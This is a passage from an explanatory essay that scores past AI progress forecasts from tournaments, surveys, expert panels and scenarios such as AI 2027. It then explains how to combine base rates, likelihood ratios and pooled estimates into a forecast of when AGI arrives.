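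Prieto attributes the biggest errors in the compute forecasts to temporary rises in the price of graphics chips, caused by supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Some other compute questions were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The tournament is therefore weak evidence about the compute that developers use to train AI, but it does show that chip prices can depart from their trend for a year or two, even if they later return to it.

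Forecasters underestimated spending. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and experts expected $65 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, seems to have cost around $60 million or more, and developers paid for larger runs before the end of 2024. A hardware-based forecast needs estimates of both chip prices and spending, and people have misjudged the two in opposite directions.

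### The survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked its readers around the start of 2025 to forecast the year's progress. Epoch AI, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project reviewed the answers of 421 people. Most respondents had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. They were far more bullish than the researchers AI Impacts surveys.

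Their median forecasts of the best benchmark scores by the end of 2025 compare with the results as follows:

- FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems: 40 percent forecast, 40.7 percent reached
- RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks on which 1 matches a human expert baseline: 1.1 forecast, 1.13 reached
- SWE-bench Verified, real software problems: 88 percent forecast, 80.9 percent reached
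- OSWorld, everyday computer tasks: 60 percent forecast, 72.6 percent reached
- Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks: 62 percent forecast, 82 percent reached

This result was much better than those of the earlier contests, but the near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath involved some luck. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2 percent to about 24 percent. Forecasts made before the announcement were much too low, those made afterwards were about 10 percent too high, and the overall median fell between them.

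On Cybench, some respondents ignored the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing scores that would make their models look dangerous. Respondents made a related mistake about OpenAI's ratings of how much its models could help someone cause a catastrophe. They gave a 30 percent chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, and it did. They did better on cybersecurity and on models acting autonomously, giving 60 and 65 percent chances of an increase, and both ratings rose. Their average Brier score over the three ratings was 0.26, almost the same as if they had said 50 percent each time.

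Revenue was the largest miss. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but they were earning $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, and the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold. Respondents also expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

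Respondents could also give an 80 percent interval for each answer. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81 percent of these intervals contained the result, close to the ideal of 80 percent, but for revenue only 58 percent did. The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini scored AI forecasts made by readers of his website and found that their intervals were generally too narrow. People who give accurate intervals for familiar benchmarks may therefore still misjudge how uncertain they should be about less familiar quantities.

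### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel began making forecasts in 2025. Murphy and colleagues chose members policymakers would be likely to consult, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy experts. Benjamin Todd, who also joined the panel, compares its forecasts and his own with events up to October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

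In August 2025 Todd expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 32 percent by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The score reached 40 percent a year before then and 94 percent by September 2026. Todd and most of the panel had predicted less progress by the end of 2026 than AI Digest's respondents had predicted, about eight months earlier, for the end of 2025. Expertise and more recent information don't seem to have corrected the experts' general expectation of slower progress.

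The panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. Todd's forecast of 23 percent by the end of 2026 was well above average, but the best score had already reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. Most panellists expected the 80 percent time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. They expected people to use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7 percent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July.

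Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion. He thinks this may prove too high, but he expects the actual figure to fall within his interval.

Forecasts about original mathematics were even further off. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians have not yet validated it, and doing so could take years. If it holds, the median forecast was 28 years too late. Todd had given such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. He made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it fantasy.

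Cotra had a similar experience with a less famous target, her January 2026 prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), where she scores her forecasts five months early, she says she first thought events had clearly refuted the prediction, then found the case more ambiguous. Many months can pass between proving a theorem, submitting the paper and having it accepted, so a forecaster can be wrong about what AI can do and still be right about what a journal accepts that year.

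### Detailed scenarios

A scenario makes many connected predictions. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, which anticipated chatbots that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and American controls on chip exports. *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his later co-authors, lists some of his misses. He expected the export controls in 2024 and AI systems to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda that did not materialise. His forecast is one of the most impressive of the period, but, like the dates that Kurzweil and Legg gave, it gets attention partly because it looks good in hindsight.

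*AI 2027* is a better test because it drew wide attention when it came out in April 2025. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, or roughly six months of the scenario's progress in the nine months to the end of 2025. Todd cites a later estimate of 70 to 90 percent and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

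If these rates continued, a milestone dated to the end of 2027 in the scenario would arrive in mid-2029 at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, or in spring 2028 at 90 percent. But in the scenario, progress accelerates as AI takes over AI research, so a constant ratio may not last. If that feedback is weaker than in the scenario, actual progress will fall further behind each year.

The scenario's forecasts were too high for a coding benchmark and too low for revenue. It had coding agents scoring 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, but *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, records 80 percent in August and 82 percent at the end of September. (AI Digest's official figure for the end of the year was 80.9 percent, so the two sources evidently did not count the same results.) The scenario had the leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was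 earning about $65 billion.

The AI Futures Project overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025. In a reply to readers, it attributes the error to the fact that METR had not yet published its trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. This error matters more than missing a benchmark score by a few points, because the rest of the scenario depends on research speed. It also shows why a single measure of overall pace can mislead, since higher revenue than forecast does not make up for a shortfall in the research speedup that is supposed to produce AGI.

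*AI 2027* described the path its authors thought most likely, but their median dates were later than the scenario's. A forecaster whose most likely date is 2027 and whose median is 2029 should not be surprised if events run somewhat behind the scenario.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used hardware more directly in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that argued AGI was plausible by 2027. He added up expected gains in compute and algorithms and judged what they would make possible. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), one reader's assessment, counts three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fall far behind. Counting compute could not have helped much with that prediction, because the outcome depended on which companies chose to publish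 their models and how quickly competitors learned from the leaders.

### Forecasts that were too fast, and caution that held

The heads of AI companies are the main group that Todd considers too optimistic. He suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. In April 2024, Elon Musk said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably exist by the end of 2025, or within two years. 2025 ended without such an AI. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. In October, he claimed that this had come true in many teams at Anthropic and some other companies, but it was clearly not yet true of programmers in general.

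Todd's rule is plausible but rough. Nobody has assembled a full list of what company leaders predicted, and the most extravagant claims get the most attention. The rule also comes from claims about the near future. A leader who promises AGI in five years may not be late by the same factor, since people may exaggerate more when nobody will check the result soon.

Some predictions are mainly about what companies will announce. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated claims, includes journalist Kevin Roose's prediction that at least one company would say it had built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. Anyone can check whether a company has said this, but that won't show whether the system can do a human's job.

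Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, has one of the longest public records of cautious forecasts. In January 2018, when several companies were promising driverless cars within a few years, he published dated predictions about cars, robots and space travel, and he has reviewed them every January since. He was right that driverless cars would take much longer than promised. Many of his other dates have yet to arrive. For example, he predicted that a robot able to help an elderly person with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would come no earlier than 2028.

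Brooks has also underestimated the pace of progress. He said that 2032 was the earliest that a driverless taxi service would take people to and from anywhere they liked within part of a major American city. On a plain reading of that forecast, Waymo was doing this for the general public in San Francisco by 2024, although its cars can get help from remote staff. His record supports caution about physical machines more than caution about AI in general.

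The cautious forecast most relevant to transformative AI was that the economy would not change much. According to Todd, most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and none have appeared. Todd made the same prediction while arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. The forecast deserves only modest credit, because nearly everyone agreed with it, growth rarely changes much in two years, and anyone who repeated it annually would be right until the year AI transformed the economy.

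### Comparing the methods

The clearest comparison is between people who expected AI progress to return to its older pace and people who expected its recent pace to continue. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something in between. METR measured the time horizon of o1, released in December 2024, at about 40 minutes. Doubling every seven months, the older pace, would give 2 hours 40 minutes by February 2026, 14 months later. Doubling every four months, the recent pace, would give 7.5 hours, and a forecast halfway between, counting in doublings, would give about 4.5 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that February was 12 hours, with an interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours, so only the four-month forecast falls inside the interval.

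This calculation benefits from hindsight, since someone in early 2025 had only about a year of data on the faster trend. A different starting model would also change the numbers. But the result is consistent with the mistakes that forecasters describe, and the other exercises give little reason to think that using the older pace would have worked better.

Todd also found that he had been extrapolating scores incorrectly. On many benchmarks, going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20. A score that doubles every six months will rise from 2 to 32 percent in two years, but a forecaster who sees the first two-point gain and adds two more points every six months will expect only 10 percent. Near the top of the scale, it is easy to forecast too high instead, because scores rise more slowly as the remaining problems get harder or turn out to contain errors. The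 forecast of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified may be an example.

| Method or group | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Older trend, calculated afterwards | Time horizon of 2 hours 40 minutes in February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Recent trend, calculated afterwards | Time horizon of 7.5 hours in February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Paid crowd on Hypermind, 2021 | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | It happened |
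| AI experts, 2022 | 8.6% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | It happened |
| AI Digest readers, 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| AI Digest readers, 2025 | $16 billion combined revenue by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| Expert panel, 2025 | 80% time horizon of 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Scenario (*AI 2027*) | 85% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 | 80% in August 2025 |
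| Scenario (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion revenue for the leading company, September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Company leader (Amodei, 2025) | AI writing 90% of code by September 2025 | Not in general |
| Most forecasters | No large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026 | None so far |

AI experts did better on AI questions than superforecasters. On the four outcomes in the 2022 tournament, experts gave the actual results an average probability of 25 percent, while superforecasters gave them 10 percent. Superforecasters tend to assume that things will change slowly, which works well for most political and economic questions but probably hurt them here. Steinhardt's ranking of the forecasts for 2023 also put the experts ahead, but it is weaker evidence. The tournament asked about 2024, so he had to judge its forecasts by comparing them with Metaculus's more recent ones, and he was also ranking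 his own forecasts.

Writing down a number also seems to help. In 2022 Steinhardt thought, from conversations with AI researchers, that they were doing even worse than other forecasters. Once experts made formal forecasts with some money at stake, they did better than he had expected. Researchers' casual opinions, which journalists often quote, may be less accurate than forecasts they know will be scored.

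Detailed scenarios are harder to rank. *AI 2027* had done well by 2026, but its team also knew a lot about AI and followed recent trends closely, and either could explain its accuracy. Comparing it with one survey median isn't a fair test of scenario writing as a method. A fair test would need the same people to make some forecasts by writing scenarios and others without them.

Forecasters may have already learned from their earlier mistakes. Prieto was about 80 percent confident in 2023 that Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks, but he did not expect the bias to stay the same. AI Digest's respondents later made forecasts that were close or too high on three of five benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that its experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact by spring 2026. Someone who now moves every forecast earlier because forecasters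 underestimated progress in 2022 may be correcting for an error that forecasters have already fixed.

### Why the best scores do not pick out a date

These exercises contain far fewer independent tests than questions. A single new model can raise scores on mathematics, programming and computer use together, and Epoch AI found that performance on the survey's five benchmarks was strongly related. If every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.7, all five would provide little more information than one. The survey's 421 respondents do not add independent tests, because they were all predicting the same few events.

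People also choose benchmarks on which they expect progress. A test on which every system scores zero for years is dull to forecast. Tests also need answers that a computer can check, which makes their tasks easier to train on. In Steinhardt's 2021 contest, AI progressed more slowly than forecast on only one benchmark, which measured resistance to deliberately misleading images. Contests with more questions about reliability, physical work or judgment might have found a smaller bias, or none.

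Forecasters who were accurate in the short run did not agree about the long run. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. In AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate in forecasting benchmark results as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was well within what chance would produce. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI if only one of them thinks the tests measure most of what matters.

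The short-run record suggests that many people underestimated how fast AI would improve. The predicted dates for AGI that have already passed were all too early, but that is true of any date that passes before AGI arrives. A person can make both mistakes, by underestimating progress on every benchmark and still overestimating how close that progress brings AI to doing everyone's job.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* warns that nobody has tested superforecasters over such long periods. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030, and one is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and AI experts 9 percent, so unless he does, the two groups' scores on the question will differ little.

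## How can these methods be combined into one forecast?

No method has a good enough record to rely on alone for the date of AGI. One way to combine several is to start from a base rate and adjust it for the evidence it leaves out. The following example uses made-up judgments about that evidence, so it is not a recommended forecast.

### A worked update

The forecaster first chooses the target and the deadline. Suppose the target is AGI as Davidson defines it, including his limit on cost, and the deadline is the end of 2036. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, his central calendar-year estimate gives a prior of 2.6 percent, or odds of about 1 to 37.

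The forecaster then adjusts the prior for what AI systems have done. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if AGI is coming by 2036 than if it is not. A ratio of 5 turns odds of 1 to 37 into 5 to 37, which is a probability of 12 percent.

| Prior | Evidence 5 times likelier | 20 times likelier | 100 times likelier |
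|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 4% | 16% | 48% |
| 2.6% | 12% | 35% | 73% |
| 5.6% | 23% | 54% | 86% |

The top and bottom rows use first-trial probabilities of 1/1,000 and 1/100, the ends of Davidson's preferred range. The judgment about the evidence matters more than the prior, because the likelihood ratios differ twentyfold between those rows while the prior odds differ about sixfold.

### How to defend a likelihood ratio

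A forecaster can estimate this ratio by judging two probabilities, the chance of seeing systems as capable as those of 2026 if AGI arrives by 2036 and the chance of seeing them if it doesn't. The first probability can't exceed 100 percent, so a ratio of 100 requires the second to be 1 percent or less. That means that out of a hundred possible histories in which AGI doesn't arrive by 2036, at most one would have systems this capable by 2026. A ratio of 20 allows up to five such histories, and a ratio of 5 allows up to twenty.

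Earlier breakthroughs are a reason for caution. Simon and Newell's programs impressed experts in the 1950s, and AlphaGo did in 2016, but AGI did not follow within ten years of either. Today's systems are stronger evidence because they can do far more kinds of work. Still, a forecaster should be able to explain why the same reasoning would not have produced a false alarm in 2016.

To have a high ratio, evidence must also count strongly against AGI arriving slightly after 2036. On the same prior, the chance that AGI arrives between 2037 and 2060 is 5.8 percent, about twice the chance that it arrives by 2036. Suppose systems like today's are equally likely whether AGI arrives by 2036 or between 2037 and 2060, and 100 times less likely if it arrives after 2060 or never. The chance of AGI by 2060 then rises to 90 percent, but the chance by 2036 rises only to 28 percent. Even evidence that completely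 ruled out AGI arriving after 2060 or never would raise the chance by 2036 only to 31 percent.

To justify a higher probability, the forecaster needs evidence that distinguishes AGI in 2035 from AGI in 2045. Current AI capabilities are unlikely to be enough, but their rate of improvement might be. Trends in time horizons and arguments about AI speeding up its own development therefore matter most at this step.

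Evidence can also lower a forecast. In 2021 Davidson thought the gap between existing systems and AGI should make people doubt that it would arrive within a few years. How strongly they should doubt it depended on the size of the gap, the speed of progress, how steady progress would be, and how confident they were in those judgments. The same evidence can have a ratio below 1 for AGI by 2028 and above 1 for AGI by 2036. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a post from an AI safety organisation, judged that full automation of AI research within three years had become roughly half as likely. A fall from 20 to 10 percent, for example, corresponds to a ratio of 4/9.

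### Pooling separate estimates

Sometimes a forecaster has several finished estimates and can't trace the evidence behind each. Suppose three people give AGI by 2036 a chance of 3, 20 and 60 percent. The plain average is 28 percent. The other common method is to convert the estimates to odds and take their geometric mean:

(0.031 × 0.25 × 1.5)^(1/3) ≈ 0.23,

which is a probability of 18 percent.

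The geometric mean gives very low estimates more influence than the plain average does. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this as taking experts seriously when they assign low probabilities. If the most sceptical person said 0.01 percent instead of 3, the plain average would fall to 27 percent, but the geometric mean would fall to 3 percent. This helps if the sceptic knows something the others don't, but it is a serious fault if the sceptic is overconfident.

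Averaging the probabilities directly is right when exactly one of the estimates is correct and nobody knows which. For example, if one model assumes that current methods can reach AGI and another assumes that they can't, the forecaster should average the two results, weighting each by the chance that its assumption is true. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging in a similar case, where someone hears 1 percent from one expert and 10 percent from another and doesn't know whom to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5 percent, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2 percent.

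The geometric mean is usually better for combining the considered opinions of people who have seen much of the same evidence. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling methods on 69 geopolitical questions and found the geometric mean more accurate than the plain average. It did better again in a later test on about 850 Metaculus questions, with a Brier score of 0.116 against 0.122 for the average. Both methods gave more weight to recent forecasts in that test. Without that weighting the scores were 0.130 and 0.138, so the weighting mattered more than the formula. These questions resolved fairly soon, so the results are only moderate evidence about forecasts of AGI.

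Neither method is right if the forecasters have separate evidence. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets the geometric method as averaging experts' evidence, but separate pieces of evidence should be added together. Suppose two people start from the 2.6 percent prior and each finds different evidence with a ratio of 5. Each will forecast 12 percent, so either kind of average will also be 12 percent. Someone who knew both pieces of evidence would use a ratio of 25 and forecast 40 percent. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) explains that averaging counts the shared prior twice and so stays too close to it.

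Researchers often correct for this by extremizing, which means moving the pooled forecast further from 50 percent. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that a small adjustment is more likely to help than to hurt. With a prior as low as 2.6 percent, however, extremizing can move the forecast in the wrong direction. Doubling the log-odds of the 12 percent forecast would lower it to about 2 percent, although the right answer is 40 percent.

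### Errors in combining

The most tempting mistake is to count the same evidence several times. Suppose a forecaster assigns a ratio of 4 to longer time horizons, 4 to rising index scores and 3 to AI companies' revenue. Multiplying them gives 48 and raises the 2.6 percent prior to 57 percent. But all three partly reflect the same improvements in the same models. If together they justify a ratio of only 6, the probability rises only to 14 percent. Surveys can also lead to double counting. Davidson suggests moving towards the dates respondents give if one trusts them, but respondents have seen the same AI systems, so a forecaster who has already allowed for those systems should move less. Averaging the updated forecast with the original prior is also a mistake, because it counts the prior twice.

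Methods that share an input need less combined weight than independent ones. If three models use the same projection of compute and each gives 40 percent, while an estimate from economic history gives 5 percent, the average of all four is 31 percent. Counting the three models as one source lowers the average to 22.5 percent. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI companies also share social networks and incentives, so their errors can be correlated even when their models differ.

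A forecast can depend on hardware through the trend it extrapolates or the definition it uses. The Redwood post extrapolated to month-long tasks at 80 percent reliability in about four years, but its author was not confident in the result, partly because growth in compute would probably slow around the end of that period. Davidson's definition of AGI depends on hardware because it limits how much the system can cost. A system that can do every job but costs four times as much as a person doesn't qualify. If the price of compute halves every two and a half years, the same system will qualify five years later, even if its abilities haven't improved.

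Stating the assumption about compute shows how much the forecast depends on it. For example, a forecaster might give AGI by 2036 a 40 percent chance if compute keeps growing at its recent rate and 15 percent if growth stalls. With a 70 percent chance of continued growth, the overall forecast is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 15, or 32.5 percent. News about chip supply would then change the probability of continued growth but not the two conditional estimates.

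Forecasts of different events need to be converted to the same event before they are averaged. The average of an AGI forecast and a transformative AI forecast, for example, would not estimate the probability of either. To convert the AGI forecast, suppose AGI has a 35 percent chance of arriving by 2036, and transformative AI has a 40 percent chance of arriving by then if AGI does and a 3 percent chance if it does not. The chance of transformative AI by 2036 is then 0.35 × 40 + 0.65 × 3, or about 16 percent.

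A precise calculation can make a forecast look more certain than it is. A forecaster who finds any ratio between 5 and 100 defensible should publish the resulting range, 12 to 73 percent, beside the central figure. Leaving some probability for the whole approach being wrong also helps. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project's models gave 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder, but one member of the group put the median date at 2030, partly because the models might be mistaken or incomplete.

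### How much weight should the outside view get?

The argument for giving outside views the most weight is that people can easily choose likelihood ratios that suit their views. Someone excited by a new model can choose a ratio of 50, a sceptic can choose 2, and neither has data to prove the other wrong. Simple rules also did at least as well as individual forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament.

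The case for using an outside view only as a starting point is that it ignores the most informative evidence. Davidson writes that his kind of prior isn't useful when the evidence it excludes is highly reliable and informative, as with an iPhone whose release date Apple has already announced. It is also less useful when people can measure what fraction of the work is done and how fast they are completing the rest. AI is an intermediate case, because people can measure its progress in many ways but don't know how much work remains.

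The starting-point view is more convincing. Keeping the forecast for 2036 between 5 and 8 percent requires a ratio of only 2 or 3. Yet the same prior gives an 83 percent chance that AGI will not arrive this century. The forecaster would therefore have to believe that systems as capable as today's would be fairly common more than 70 years before AGI. That is possible if current methods are a dead end, but it needs an argument beyond the base rate.

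### Recording the forecast

A forecast that others can score needs a written definition of the target, a deadline, a probability and a person or test that will decide the outcome. Giving probabilities for several years is better than giving a median date, because it shows how uncertain the forecaster is and makes odd assumptions easier to spot. In 2022 Cotra gave transformative AI about a 35 percent chance by 2036, 50 percent by 2040 and 60 percent by 2050. These figures implied a 23 percent chance of arrival between 2036 and 2040 but only a 20 percent chance between 2040 and 2050, assuming in each case that it had not arrived before the period began. When readers questioned the sudden drop, she explained that the boom in spending on compute could not last. The forecast's shape depended on a hardware assumption that the median alone would not have shown.

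The record should also include the prior, the likelihood ratio and the reasons for both, so that readers can trace a later change to particular evidence. Adding predictions that test the same reasoning and will resolve within a year or two also helps. A forecaster whose high ratio depends on rapid progress could predict METR's 80 percent time horizon for the end of each year. If progress falls well short of the prediction, the forecaster should lower the ratio. Keeping old versions of the record prevents people from remembering only their best guesses.

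### Planning for several dates

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They also want forecasters to ask how forecast dates would change under different policies, because a government that knows an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still doesn't know whether its actions would change that chance.

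Some preparations are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems. Others make sense only if it arrives around a certain date. Strict safety rules aimed at imminent AGI could burden small companies and delay useful research if AGI is decades away, while waiting could leave governments unprepared if it is close. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing security measures on what AI has been shown to do, and adjusting employment policy as effects on jobs appear. Governments would still need to build retraining programmes and unemployment insurance in advance, because these take years to set up.

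They also recommend choosing events that would prompt a government to reconsider its plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. These triggers need to be defined as carefully as a forecast. If METR's trend continues, a 50 percent time horizon of two working weeks could arrive by mid-2027, but a system that fails half the time on tidy test tasks might still be unable to finish a real project. Sarma and colleagues also warn against making the response automatic, because AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and none of them changed policy dramatically. A trigger is therefore more useful if it commits officials to hold a review by a specific date and decide on the response then.
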